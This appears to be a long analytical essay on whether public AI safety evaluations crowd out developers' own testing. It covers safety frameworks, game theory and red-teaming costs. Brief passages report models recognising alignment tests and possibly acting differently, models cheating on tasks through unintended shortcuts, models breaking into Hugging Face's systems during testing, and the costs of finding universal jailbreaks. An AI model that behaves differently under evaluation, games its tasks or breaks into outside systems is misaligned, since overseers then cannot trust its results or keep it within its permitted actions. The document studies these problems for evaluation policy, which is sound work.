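Aoyagi's *The Crowding-in Effect of Public Information on Private Information Acquisition* describes another way public information can lead people to acquire more private information, this time in financial markets. A trader with private information about a share limits how much they buy, because dealers raise the price when they see heavy demand. Public information makes dealers rely less on the orders they see. The trader can then buy more before the price moves, which makes private information more valuable. Public information also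 has the ordinary crowding-out effect, so as it improves, the trader first acquires more private information and then less. The crowding-in is stronger when there are few informed traders and when dealers can't observe how much the trader has learned.

Aoyagi's mechanism probably has little bearing on safety testing. Frontier developers are also few, and outsiders don't see most of their testing, but a developer choosing its safeguards isn't trying to trade on its findings before someone else adjusts a price. The yes-or-no case seems much more relevant, since companies do tie decisions to thresholds.

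### Do developers follow their rivals?

The best written evidence on α comes from safety frameworks, the policies in which developers say how they will handle dangerous capabilities. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examines the frameworks of the thirteen organisations that had published one by October 2025. At least six refer, explicitly or implicitly, to a model's risk relative to competitors' models.

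OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the clearest clause on rivalry. According to Williams and colleagues, the clause lets OpenAI lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

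Google DeepMind's framework allows it to adjust the security around a model if public models with weaker security are at least as capable. Meta counts a model as reaching its critical threshold only if a catastrophe would not happen without that model, so a rival's model that could enable the same catastrophe could in principle keep Meta's below the threshold. Microsoft and Amazon compare their models with tools already available, which may include competitors' tools.

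The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, allowed the company to loosen restrictions because of a competitor only in an extreme emergency. A version from October 2024 made this easier, and in February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported that the company had narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a dangerous model. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* summarises the company's argument that if it slowed down to add protections while others didn't, it would fall behind and less responsible developers could take the lead.

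The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also has commitments that strengthen safeguards. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay its own models until it can. If one competitor adopts a significantly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay anything. These are complements too, because Anthropic does more when its rivals do more.

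Another commitment fits the game less well. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will require a strong safety case and delay as needed until it no longer has a significant lead. This response depends on how capable its rivals' models are, but A measures only their safeguards.

How far a developer should follow its rivals depends on the hazard. A terrorist who wants help with a weapon can look for the model that is easiest to misuse. If an unprotected model is already available, strict safeguards on another model prevent less harm. Williams and colleagues note that this argument works only if attackers know about the weaker model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using both. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. Even so, α is probably positive for misuse.

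The effect of rivalry should be closer to zero for accidents. Bad health advice from a company's model harms that company's users, whatever safeguards other companies have. This is less obvious for loss of control. Suppose two models each have an independent 1% chance of causing the same catastrophe. If one developer makes its model safe, the total risk falls from 1.99% to 1%, a gain of 0.99 percentage points. If the other model had a 50% chance instead, the gain would still be 0.5 points. A developer that cared about the total risk would therefore have almost as much reason to be careful if its rival were somewhat careless as if its rival were perfectly safe.

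Commercial pressure could make α positive for every hazard, since safeguards cost money and take time. But developers also have commercial reasons to differ from rivals. Williams and colleagues mention that a company known for safety may attract customers, partners and staff, have more influence over future regulation, and suffer less damage to its reputation after an incident. Part of this advantage disappears if rivals catch up, so such a company has most to gain when its rivals are lax, which would make safeguards substitutes.

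Developers could also free-ride on each other's safeguards. If governments intervene only when the whole industry looks careless, strong safeguards at one company make it less risky for another to spend less on its own. A company is unlikely to say in a published policy that it would do this, so the frameworks may make α look more positive than it is.

On balance, the evidence favours complements for misuse and a response near zero for accidents. The frameworks don't give a value for α, and they more often describe what companies may do than what they have done. In July 2026 Anthropic wrote that the situation it was most worried about, in which one developer pauses for safety while others continue without strong protections, had not yet arisen. An α above 1/2 would mean that a developer matches more than half of every change in its rivals' safeguards, which seems unlikely given how many conditions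 OpenAI's clause contains. The sudden collapse in testing at α = 0.75 is therefore less plausible than the moderate extra crowding-out shown in the table at α = 0.5, and even that may be an overestimate.

### A handful of unequal firms

Ui's game assumes infinitely many identical developers, each too small to affect the average, and their private information stays private. None of these assumptions holds for frontier AI companies, but some of the differences matter more than others.

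Ui's equilibrium condition still holds with a small number of firms if they are identical and choose their safeguards at the same time. With infinitely many rivals, individual testing errors cancel out in the average, but with four rivals whose errors are independent, the average error has a quarter of the variance of one rival's error. A developer can't reduce this uncertainty by testing for θ, so it doesn't change how much testing is worthwhile.

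In practice, though, companies release models one after another. A developer that releases first may choose stronger safeguards in the hope that others will copy them, and Anthropic lists setting an example among the ways it hopes to raise industry standards. If developers are modelled as a continuum, none has this incentive, because no single developer can affect what the others see.

Differences between firms are a bigger problem. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The companies clearly start with different written commitments, though their actual practices may differ more or less than these scores do.

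Some of the clauses depend on the least careful rival, while the game uses the average. Suppose a developer has four rivals, all with safeguards of strength 10, and one of them drops to 6. The average falls by 1, so with α = 0.5 the developer lowers its safeguards by 0.5. If it follows the weakest rival with the same slope, it lowers them by 2. It also responds suddenly rather than gradually, because a clause like OpenAI's has no effect until a rival crosses a threshold. A single α can't describe this well. A better starting point would be linear-quadratic games in networks, where players can care about some rivals more than others. The companion paper by Ui refers to work on these games by other economists.

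Developers also read each other's system cards, so they learn from each other's internal testing. If a public report leads one developer to test less, its rivals may learn less from its next card. Developers can also learn something about each other's safeguards directly from the cards, whereas in Ui's game they have to infer A from what they know about θ. Williams and colleagues warn that cards are a poor basis for comparing safeguards, because they may be incomplete, use different tests or exaggerate a model's performance, and because companies keep some protections secret.

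Before OpenAI lowers its safeguards, it has to confirm rigorously that a rival lacks comparable ones. Anthropic needs strong evidence before it commits to matching its rivals. Independent reports, such as a public tracker of how every company's models respond to the same attacks, could make both comparisons easier. Publication might then raise α as well as τ.

In Ui's game, a higher α gives developers more reason to test. If a report raised public precision from 2 to 4 and α from 0 to 0.5, private information would increase from 1 bit to 1.27 bits, whereas the higher precision alone would halve it. The increase comes from developers using their own tests to predict one another. But to the extent that the report shows them their rivals' safeguards directly, they would not need the extra testing and would not do it.

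## What does a public report tell a developer, and what does it cost the developer?

The calculations so far assume that a public report covers the same hazard as the developer's own tests and takes no staff time to use. Real reports often cover a different hazard or a different version of the model, and they do take staff time. A less relevant report displaces less of the developer's testing, but time spent on any report can leave less time for testing.

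### What publication adds

An evaluator that tests a model before release often gives its findings to the developer first, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra. A developer can therefore learn something new about its own model from a public report mainly when the evaluator works without the developer, as the American centre did with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The developer's rivals can also learn from the report. Some evaluators might not test at all if they couldn't publish, and the developer would then lose their private findings too.

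### What the tests measure

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) separates tests that compare models from tests that measure the most a model can do. A fair comparison needs the same tasks, budget and harness (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) for every model. To find one model's limit, an evaluator should use whatever harness and budget produce that model's best performance. Public reports that rank many models need fair comparisons, but a developer deciding whether its model is dangerous needs a test of the model's limit.

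The choice can change the result a lot. OpenAI cites a cyber test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so that score was a lower bound on what the model could do.

A public test result sets a lower bound on what a model can do, and that bound is much more useful when it is high. If the test finds that a model can break into a company network, the developer has little reason to check whether it can. If the model fails, the developer has almost as much reason to test as before, because the model might have succeeded with a better harness or a larger budget. In the theoretical model with normally distributed beliefs, good and bad news of equal precision reduce the developer's testing by equal amounts. For capability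 tests, an alarming result probably reduces testing more than a reassuring one, though it may also give the developer new work on safeguards.

Some hazards hardly appear in public reports. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, whereas much of the risk depends on how developers use the models internally. During safety testing in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, argued that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. A public report that doesn't cover internal use can't replace a developer's own checks on it.

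What developers can learn from a report also depends on which version of the model was tested. A developer tests many unfinished versions, while an outsider usually sees one or two. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, warn that a company could even give evaluators one version and customers another, and suggest giving each version an identifier that outsiders can check. The model's developer can judge how far the findings apply to its product because it knows which version the evaluator tested, but its rivals often can't.

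Outsiders also usually see less of the model than the developer does. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of access in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. With black-box access, evaluators can send requests and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internal data, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access lets evaluators examine the whole model and retrain it. Most external evaluators have only black-box access, while the developer has full access. OpenAI has given METR and Apollo access to reasoning traces since GPT-5, which helps them look for deception, but readers of the published report see at most a few extracts.

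Readers may not even know what access the evaluator had. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports, some by developers and some by outsiders, on how fully they described the evaluation process. Thirteen gave no information about access or resources such as time and computing, and none gave a full account. A developer reading about its own model already knows much of this, but a rival has to guess how hard the evaluator tried.

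Evaluators also have good reasons to leave details out of public reports. A description of a working attack could help criminals, and test questions about weapons can themselves be dangerous. A developer that reads only the score knows that its model failed but not on which requests, so it has to do its own red-teaming to find and fix the weakness.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) says that outside assessments can complement internal safety processes but do not replace them. The Forum is an industry body, and a developer short of time might still use outside assessments as a replacement. But for most kinds of test, the differences in content between outside and internal assessments support the Forum's position. A public report comes closest to replacing internal work when the developer would otherwise have run a standard capability benchmark on the finished model.

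### A report on one hazard out of two

Suppose a developer faces a cyber hazard θ₁ and a biological hazard θ₂, which are independent. It chooses separate safeguards for each, and its loss is the sum of the two squared errors. Let *s* stand for all of its test results. By the chain rule,

I(θ₁, θ₂; *s*) = I(θ₁; *s*) + I(θ₂; *s* | θ₁).

The last term is what the results reveal about the biological hazard to someone who already knows the cyber hazard. Because the hazards are independent, this is at least I(θ₂; *s*). The total cost of testing is therefore at least the cost of what the developer learns about each hazard taken alone, and running separate tests achieves this minimum. If *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the variances that remain after testing, the developer minimises

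*v*₁ + (λ/2) ln(σ₁²/*v*₁) + *v*₂ + (λ/2) ln(σ₂²/*v*₂).

No term contains both *v*₁ and *v*₂, so the problem splits in two. The lemma Ui uses applies to each half, and the developer tests each hazard until its variance is λ/2. A cyber report changes only σ₁², so it reduces cyber testing and leaves biological testing unchanged.

Hébert and La'O (2020), in *Information Acquisition, Efficiency, and Non-Fundamental Volatility*, write the entropy cost for any number of normally distributed unknowns as proportional to the fall in the logarithm of the determinant of their variance matrix. For independent hazards, the determinant is the product of the variances, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per hazard.

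With λ = 0.25 and a starting variance of 0.5 for each hazard, the developer does one bit of testing on each. If a cyber report raises public precision to 8, the developer stops cyber testing but still does one bit of biological testing.

Hazards aren't always independent, since a model that reasons better may be more dangerous in both fields. If the correlation is 0.5, a report that halves the variance of the cyber hazard also lowers that of the biological hazard, from 0.5 to 0.44. The information that the developer's tests provide about biology then falls from 1 bit to 0.90. Its total testing falls from 1.79 bits to 1.29, so half a bit of public information still displaces half a bit of private information, but part of the cut is in a field that the report never mentioned. (The totals are less than the sum for the two hazards because some results are informative about both.)

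The same reasoning applies when a report measures something close to what the developer wants to know. For example, it may measure the model's abilities with its safeguards off when the developer cares about the finished product. If the correlation between the two is ρ (rho), even a perfect report leaves a share 1 − ρ² of the variance in what the developer wants to know. The following results are for the one-hazard example, where the developer would do one bit of testing with no report.

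| Correlation (ρ) | Bits that a perfect report provides about the hazard | Bits of testing that remain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 1.20 | 0 |

Even a perfect report can end the developer's testing only if the correlation is at least about 0.87. At a correlation of 0.5, the report displaces only a fifth of the testing.

### Reports that arrive late

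The AI Security Institute published its cyber results for GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks after OpenAI released the model. The results came too late to affect testing before the release, but OpenAI could still have used them to change the model's safeguards or to plan tests of its successor.

A late report is less useful to a developer because models change. Suppose a developer's own tests have reduced the variance of its belief about the current model's hazard to 0.125, and the next model's hazard will differ by a random amount with variance 0.375. Without a report, the developer starts work on the next model with a variance of 0.5 and does one bit of testing. A perfect report on the current model, published after its release, would remove only 0.125 of that variance, so the developer would still do 0.79 bits of testing on the next model. If the same report had arrived before the developer tested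 the current model, it would have replaced all of that testing.

The true difference between models may be large. In the institute's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into the simulated network and GPT-6.2 Astra always did, so an accurate report on the older model would have been a poor guide to the newer one.

A report could also arrive after the developer has finished testing but before it makes its decision. Aycinena, Elbittar and colleagues studied this situation in a laboratory, with students in Guatemala and the United States, in *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?* Each student guessed whether a jar was red or blue. Of the jar's 100 balls, 60 matched its colour. The student saw four random draws for free and could buy up to five more. The researchers varied how many of the free draws the student saw before deciding whether to buy.

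Some students had seen all four free draws, three of them in one colour. Others had seen two draws in the same colour and knew that two more were coming. Both groups should have been equally confident about the jar, but the students who expected more free draws were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to buy an extra one. A single bought draw can't overturn a three-to-one lead on its own, but it might matter in combination with free draws still to come. When the draws so far were evenly split, a single extra draw could decide the answer, and students bought less often if they expected more free ones.

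A developer deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold faces a similar choice. If it already clearly favors one answer, a promised report could make a small test worth running. But in the one-hazard example, where the developer sets safeguards on a continuous scale, a report that raises precision from 2 to 4 cuts testing by half a bit if the developer reads it before testing. If the developer instead expects the report after testing but before setting safeguards, and its test results are normally distributed, it does best not to test, because the report will remove much of the error that its tests would have removed.

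At present, the findings that arrive in this interval are mostly private. A government that promised to publish its findings before every release would create the situation in the experiment, and developers' testing could increase or decrease as a result.

### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo gave GPT-5.5 questions in a setting where high scores might lead its developer to remove abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly, which is reassuring. But OpenAI reports that in 52% of samples, Apollo found at least moderate signs in the reasoning traces that the model suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the control versions. Someone who saw only the scores would have been more confident in the result than Apollo was.

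Cheating can inflate a score. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a skilled person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours when METR stopped counting successes the model achieved through unintended shortcuts.

A published benchmark can also become less informative if a developer trains its model to do well on it, or if the questions end up in the training data by accident. Bucknall and colleagues note that evaluators have reason to hide their methods as well as their questions, because developers might otherwise build models to score well on the test. Hiding both makes the score more meaningful but harder for the developer to check.

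If a developer knows that a score means little, it cuts little of its own testing in response. A meaningless score does more harm if the developer trusts it. Suppose a report appears to raise public precision from 2 to 4, but the result is a meaningless number that looks real. The developer cuts its testing from one bit to half a bit and thinks it has reached its usual variance of 0.125. Its true expected squared error is 0.25, twice what it would have been with no report, because it tested less and adjusted its safeguards to fit the meaningless number.

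A developer probably won't make this mistake often with its own model, because it knows what it trained the model on and can read all of the model's reasoning. It's more likely to be misled by a report on a rival's model. Internal tests have the same weakness, so doubts about public scores aren't always a reason to prefer private ones. Tests that simulate real use, like the ones OpenAI ran with traffic from its coding agent, may be harder for a model to recognise as tests, and few outsiders have the data to copy them.

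### Reports on other companies' models

How much a developer can learn about its own model from an evaluator's report on a competitor's model depends on the hazard. In the institute's study of cheating, the rates for five models ranged only from 7.8% to 14.1%, so a developer that hadn't tested its own model might reasonably guess that it cheats about a tenth of the time. A similar guess would be less reliable for network attacks, where two models from the same company had opposite results.

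A report can also help a rival to test. If the evaluator publishes its method, another developer can copy it instead of designing a test from scratch, and cheaper testing makes more testing worthwhile. In the one-hazard example, a method that cut the price of testing by a fifth would raise the developer's testing from 1 bit to 1.16 bits. This is a form of crowding-in, and it can happen even if the report contains no information about that developer's model.

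Some methods are expensive to copy. The evaluation company EquiStamp received a request to build a harder cyber benchmark from unpublished software flaws, and its chief executive told Axios that a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. Publishing such a test reveals the flaws, so another developer couldn't simply reuse them.

Rivals can also learn some of what is in a report that a developer keeps private. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several developers may unintentionally carry what they have learned from one to another, which they treat as a security risk.

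### What an external evaluation takes from a developer

Most of the burden of an external evaluation comes from letting someone test the model. The developer bears it even if the results stay private.

| Cost | Paid even if the results stay private | Added by publication |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | Agreeing terms, overseeing the tests, answering questions | Reviewing the text, responding to customers and journalists |
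| Model access | Running the model for the evaluator, sometimes without safeguards | None |
| Security work | Screening people, setting up temporary accounts, logging what they do | Finding details that would help attackers |
| Delay | A later release if testing overruns | None, unless the release waits for the report |
| Exposure of secrets | The evaluator may learn about the model's design and weaknesses | Rivals and attackers may learn about them too |
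| Reading and reproducing | Checking findings about the developer's own model | Studying reports on rivals' models |

Charnock and colleagues raise some specific security concerns. An evaluator who sees the model's next-word probabilities may be able to work out details of its architecture, and one who sees the safety filters may learn how to get past them. They think AI developers could manage these risks with confidentiality agreements and secure reading rooms, as companies in other industries do with similar risks. They also note that developers often volunteer for evaluations that no law requires, so the benefits may outweigh the drawbacks.

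Developers can also reduce their own burden by giving evaluators less time and access. Apollo and the AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks, and that researchers often share a single connection to the model with a usage cap. A rushed evaluation takes less work for the developer, but it also provides less information, so it is less likely to replace internal tests.

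At the other extreme, an embedded assessment would give the evaluator much the same access to the company's systems, staff and documents as an employee has. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that chief executives of frontier companies have recently committed to hosting such assessments, and recommends that they run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. These reports would cover matters that other evaluators can't see, such as how well a company monitors its own AI agents. They would be much closer in content to internal testing and would take far more of the company's time.

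Many public reports require no help from the developer, because evaluators can download an open-weight model or buy access to a released one like any other customer. The developer still has to read the report and check anything surprising in it, which can take substantial work. The Frontier Model Forum notes that repeating a test may require a nearly identical version of the model along with the exact prompts and scoring rules, and that results vary from run to run anyway. It also says that outside assessors who repeat a developer's tests more often focus on worrying results, such as surprising ones or scores near a threshold, than rerun everything. A developer that treated a public report the same way would do more testing after a surprising result, at least for a while.

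The costs of hosting can reduce internal testing even when the evaluator finds nothing. The people best able to help an outside evaluator are often the people who would otherwise be testing. If hosting takes up enough of their time to make internal testing 25% more expensive, the developer in the one-hazard example reduces its testing from 1 bit to 0.84. The fall has nothing to do with how informative the evaluation is, so it could leave the developer knowing less overall. (If the team's capacity is fixed, the loss is simply the hours it spends on the visitors.)

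This cost would come mostly from external evaluation rather than from publication. A developer that hosts testers from the American centre, which no longer publishes its research, still bears nearly all the costs in the table's middle column. Someone who compared developers with and without outside testing and attributed the whole difference to published reports would overestimate the effect of publication.

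### When reading is costly

Ui assumes that everyone absorbs the public signal without effort. In Hébert and La'O's opening example, learning anything takes effort. People can learn about the state that affects their payoffs, or about a second variable that is correlated with it but doesn't affect their payoffs. The second variable can be interpreted as a noisy public signal.

Under an entropy cost, people ignore the public signal completely and learn about the state directly, because absorbing the signal also means absorbing its errors. Suppose a report explains 80% of the variance in the hazard. A developer would have to absorb 0.71 bits of the report to gain half a bit of information about the hazard, but only half a bit from its own tests to learn the same amount. If developers faced this entropy cost when reading a report, the report would displace no testing.

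The weak point in applying this to AI developers is the assumption that a bit of information costs as much to get by reading as by red-teaming, when reading surely costs much less. In this example, if reading cost less than about 70% as much per bit as testing, the developer would do better to get its half bit from the report, and the report would displace some testing after all. A developer that has to repeat an evaluator's experiments before trusting them might be much closer to that threshold.

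The result also depends on how costs rise with information. Hébert and La'O compare the entropy cost with one based on Fisher information, which in their example is proportional to the total gain in precision. Under the Fisher cost, people do give the public signal some attention, because learning partly from it has a lower cost than learning about the state alone. They note that economists proposed alternatives of this kind because these fit behaviour in experiments better. So even if reading a report took as much effort as testing, the report might displace some testing.

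Myatt and Wallace (2012), in *Endogenous Information Acquisition in Coordination Games*, study which signals people read when they want to match both the unknown state and each other's actions. Each signal has an accuracy (how closely it reflects the state) and a clarity (how easy it is to understand). People read only the clearest signals, even if those are inaccurate, and they read fewer when matching others matters more. Pavan (2014), in *Attention, Coordination and Bounded Recall*, extends this to a wider range of payoffs. In his model, a source gets attention only if it is clear enough to justify the effort of attending to it. He also finds that people who care too much about matching each other give too much attention to clear sources and too little to accurate sources that are hard to interpret.

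A single safety score is easy to understand, while a long account of expert red-teaming may be more accurate but takes effort to interpret. If developers want to match their rivals' safeguards, the score could attract more attention and displace more of their own testing, even though the red-teaming report would be a better substitute for that testing. A company's safety researchers can probably interpret either one, so the risk is greater if executives who read only the score control the testing budget.

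## Do entropy costs describe red-teaming?

Sims proposed entropy costs to describe the effort of absorbing information that already exists, such as economic news. Red-teamers have to produce new information, and companies pay for their hours, computing and test environments. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018) illustrate the difference in *The Cost of Information* with the example of a newspaper. Rational inattention is about the reader's effort, while they want to model what the newspaper spends on finding things out. Red-teaming is much more like reporting than reading, so there is good reason to doubt that an entropy cost fits it. But public information still replaces private testing one for one under several other kinds of cost. Where it doesn't, the cause is often something other than the type of cost, such as a team that is always busy.

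### What an entropy cost implies

Under an entropy cost, the cost of a test depends on what the developer already believes. With λ = 0.25, a test that measures the hazard level with normally distributed noise and a precision of 6 costs 0.173 if the developer starts with a precision of 2. If a public report has already raised the developer's precision to 8, the same test costs only 0.070, because there is less uncertainty left to remove. A contractor who spends a week attacking a model would charge the same in both cases. The textbook-style survey *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) makes the general point that if the cost of information is a market price or a physical cost of production, it should be the same for all buyers, whatever they believe.

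Under an entropy cost, each additional piece of evidence also costs less than the last. Pomatto and colleagues give the example of a coin that lands on heads either 80% or 20% of the time, with both equally likely. One flip costs 0.19λ. An infinite number of flips reveals the coin's bias with certainty and costs 0.69λ, only about 3.6 times as much. Learning θ exactly would still have an infinite cost, because θ can take any value on a scale. But many questions in red-teaming have yes-or-no answers, such as whether any one technique defeats all of a model's safeguards. A developer could get a definite answer to any of these at a cost of at most 0.69λ.

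In the theory of entropy costs, a developer can design any test, and the test's cost depends only on how much uncertainty it removes. Suppose GDP per person is between 20,000 and 80,000 dollars. Finding out whether it is an even number would then cost no more than finding out whether it is above 50,000, although nobody could measure GDP that finely. For the same reason, learning whether a model is just above or just below a danger threshold would cost a developer no more than telling a harmless model from a very dangerous one.

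Pomatto and colleagues propose a cost that avoids these problems. They assume that two independent tests cost the sum of their separate costs, and that a test with only a 50% chance of producing a result costs half as much as one that certainly will. With two more technical conditions, the cost must have the form

C = Σ kᵢⱼ D(μᵢ‖μⱼ).

Here μᵢ is the distribution of test results when the true state is *i*, and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average strength of the evidence for *i* over *j* when *i* is true. The coefficient kᵢⱼ is large when the two states are hard to tell apart. When the states are numbers on a scale, they suggest making kᵢⱼ inversely proportional to the squared distance between the states. With that choice, finding out whether GDP is even costs about 6,700 times as much as finding out whether it is above 50,000. Observing 100 coin flips costs 100 times as much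 as observing one, and a reading with normally distributed noise costs an amount proportional to its precision.

### What red-teaming has cost

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives specific figures on attempts to get past the model's cyber safeguards. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests, or about one every 40 seconds. Another company, 10a Labs, ran over 6,700 prompts. Neither got the model to produce a working attack on its own, but Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks. Reviewing the transcripts took additional work.

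Public contests take many more hours. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that a public bug bounty for the earlier Claude Fable 5 drew about 100,000 attempts and took an estimated 1,000 hours. Participants found two breaks, each limited to a particular task, but no universal jailbreak, a technique that works across most harmful requests of a given kind.

The cost of finding a universal jailbreak varies widely between models. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the non-profit research group FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four models and estimated what an attacker using its tools would have to spend. The estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The attacks found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

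The effort red-teaming takes also varies over time and between hazards. A UK government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says the time the institute's red-teamers needed rose about 40-fold between model generations. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the institute, mentions models for which the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Getting help with biological misuse took 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content.

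The effort a search takes depends heavily on the model. Testers soon find a problem in a weak model and can stop, but they may search a strong one for weeks and still not know whether they missed something. This difference is hard to reconcile with an entropy cost, which depends only on the developer's beliefs before and after testing.

Price changes of this size could easily outweigh the effect of a public report. In the one-hazard example, the developer starts with a precision of 2 and does one bit of testing at λ = 0.25, half a bit at λ = 0.5 and none at λ = 1. The time needed to find a jailbreak isn't the price of a bit, but if that price had risen 40-fold, this developer would have stopped testing even without a report. Real developers haven't stopped, probably because the stakes have also risen and AI systems now do much of the searching.

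Automation shifts most of the expense of red-teaming to building the system and keeping it up to date. Another run then costs little more than the computing. Anthropic, for example, has an automated attacker that can make up to 400 calls to the model in a session. Before testing Fable 5.1, Anthropic improved the isolation of its test environments, dropped two tasks that no longer worked in them, added seven new ones, and reran everything on three older models to make the results comparable. It would have had to do most of this work however much information it wanted.

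### Other costs with the same result

The developer in the one-hazard example tests until its variance falls to λ/2, however much it knew at the start, so each unit of precision it gets from a report replaces one unit from its own tests. This result doesn't require an entropy cost. It holds whenever the resources needed for the next unit of precision depend only on the developer's total precision so far, whether that came from a report or from its own tests.

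Suppose, for example, that each unit of precision costs *c*. A developer with public precision τ and private precision *x* minimises

β²/(τ + *x*) + *cx*,

so it chooses *x* = β/√*c* − τ, or zero if that is negative. Each unit of public precision replaces one unit of private precision, and the total stays at β/√*c*. If β = 1 and *c* = 1/64, the total is 8, exactly as in the entropy example. The developer again does one bit of testing with no report and half a bit when a report raises public precision to 4. Only its spending is different. The report cuts spending by half under the entropy cost, from 0.173 to 0.087, but by only a third under this one, from 0.094 to 0.063.

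Ui shows in an appendix that the result also holds for a cost based on Fisher information, from a 2021 paper by Hébert and Woodford. For a single developer with normal beliefs, that cost is proportional to precision. With rivals, Ui's main results about total information also hold under this cost, so better public reports still reduce total information when α is positive and increase it when α is negative.

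Ui also works out what happens when developers can buy only noisy readings of θ, at *c* per unit of precision, and can't design their tests freely. Each developer's private precision is then

(β/√*c* − τ)/(1 − α).

With α = 0.5, each unit of public precision replaces two units of private precision. If a report raises public precision from 2 to 4, private precision falls from 12 to 8, and a developer's total information falls from 1.40 bits to 1.29. This loss of 0.11 bits is close to the 0.13 bits lost under the entropy cost, so the conclusions about rivalry don't depend much on free test design either.

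The exchange does weaken if each further unit of private precision costs more than the one before. This could happen if a developer uses its best testers and cheapest methods first. Ui (2014) proves in *The Social Value of Public Information with Convex Costs of Information Acquisition* that crowding-out is always smaller with strictly convex costs than with a constant price that leads to the same amount of testing. A developer that cuts back in response to a report drops its most expensive testing first. The remaining tests are cheaper at the margin, so more of them are worth keeping.

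The table adds a cost that rises with the square of private precision. Each of the three costs leads to one bit of testing when there is no report.

| Cost of testing | Private bits, no report (τ = 2) | Private bits, τ = 4 | Private bits, τ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Constant price per unit of precision | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Square of private precision | 1 | 0.57 | 0.24 |

With the squared cost, the developer always does some testing, because the first small amount costs almost nothing. Its total information also rises with every improvement in the report.

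Rising costs are probably a more realistic assumption for red-teaming. Automated attacks with known techniques are cheap to run but soon stop finding anything new, and skilled people are harder to add. FAR.AI estimates that for some models an expert would find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks as its low-effort attacks did. A developer that responds to a report by cutting the automated runs and keeping the experts would lose little, though it could instead cut the experts and keep the automated runs.

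### Laboratory tests

Economists have mostly tested entropy costs on people looking at screens. In four experiments, Dean and Neligh (*Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, 2018) showed people a mixture of red and blue balls and asked them to choose between options whose payoffs depended on how many balls were red. Participants had no time limit, so anyone willing to count carefully could have got every answer right.

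When the researchers varied the reward for a correct answer, 81% of participants behaved consistently with the general theory, in which people weigh the cost of information against the reward when choosing how much to get. But most responded less strongly to the reward than an entropy cost implies. With two equally likely answers, an entropy cost implies that doubling the reward squares the odds of being right, so someone who is right 75% of the time (odds of 3 to 1) should become right 90% of the time (odds of 9 to 1).

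Participants also found it easier to tell 60 red balls from 50 than 51 from 50. Under an entropy cost, the two tasks would be equally hard if the payoffs were the same.

The experiment most relevant to crowding-out varied how likely each answer was at the start. Under an entropy cost, people with different starting beliefs should look until they reach the same final beliefs, unless they are already too sure to look at all. This property is why published results would replace a developer's own testing one for one. The experiment found mixed evidence for it.

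The published paper, Dean and Neligh (2023), concludes that a more flexible cost function fits the data best. One candidate function in the earlier draft raises the entropy cost to a power. If that power were two, and the developer in the one-hazard example still did one bit of testing when there was no report, a half-bit report would displace only 0.27 bits of testing. Two is only an illustration, but any power above one would weaken both the response to rewards and the crowding-out.

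How well people balance effort and benefit seems to depend on skill and time. *A Check for Rational Inattention* (Howard, 2024) used millions of online chess moves to compare what players gained by thinking longer about a move with what they lost by having less time for later ones. Skilled players balanced the two, while weaker players spent too long on their moves. Players also departed further from rational inattention theory when short of time. *Is Attention Produced Optimally?* (Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues, 2023) found that people would pay more to make a task easier when the stakes rose, but not by as much as they should have. Practice and feedback didn't reliably correct this.

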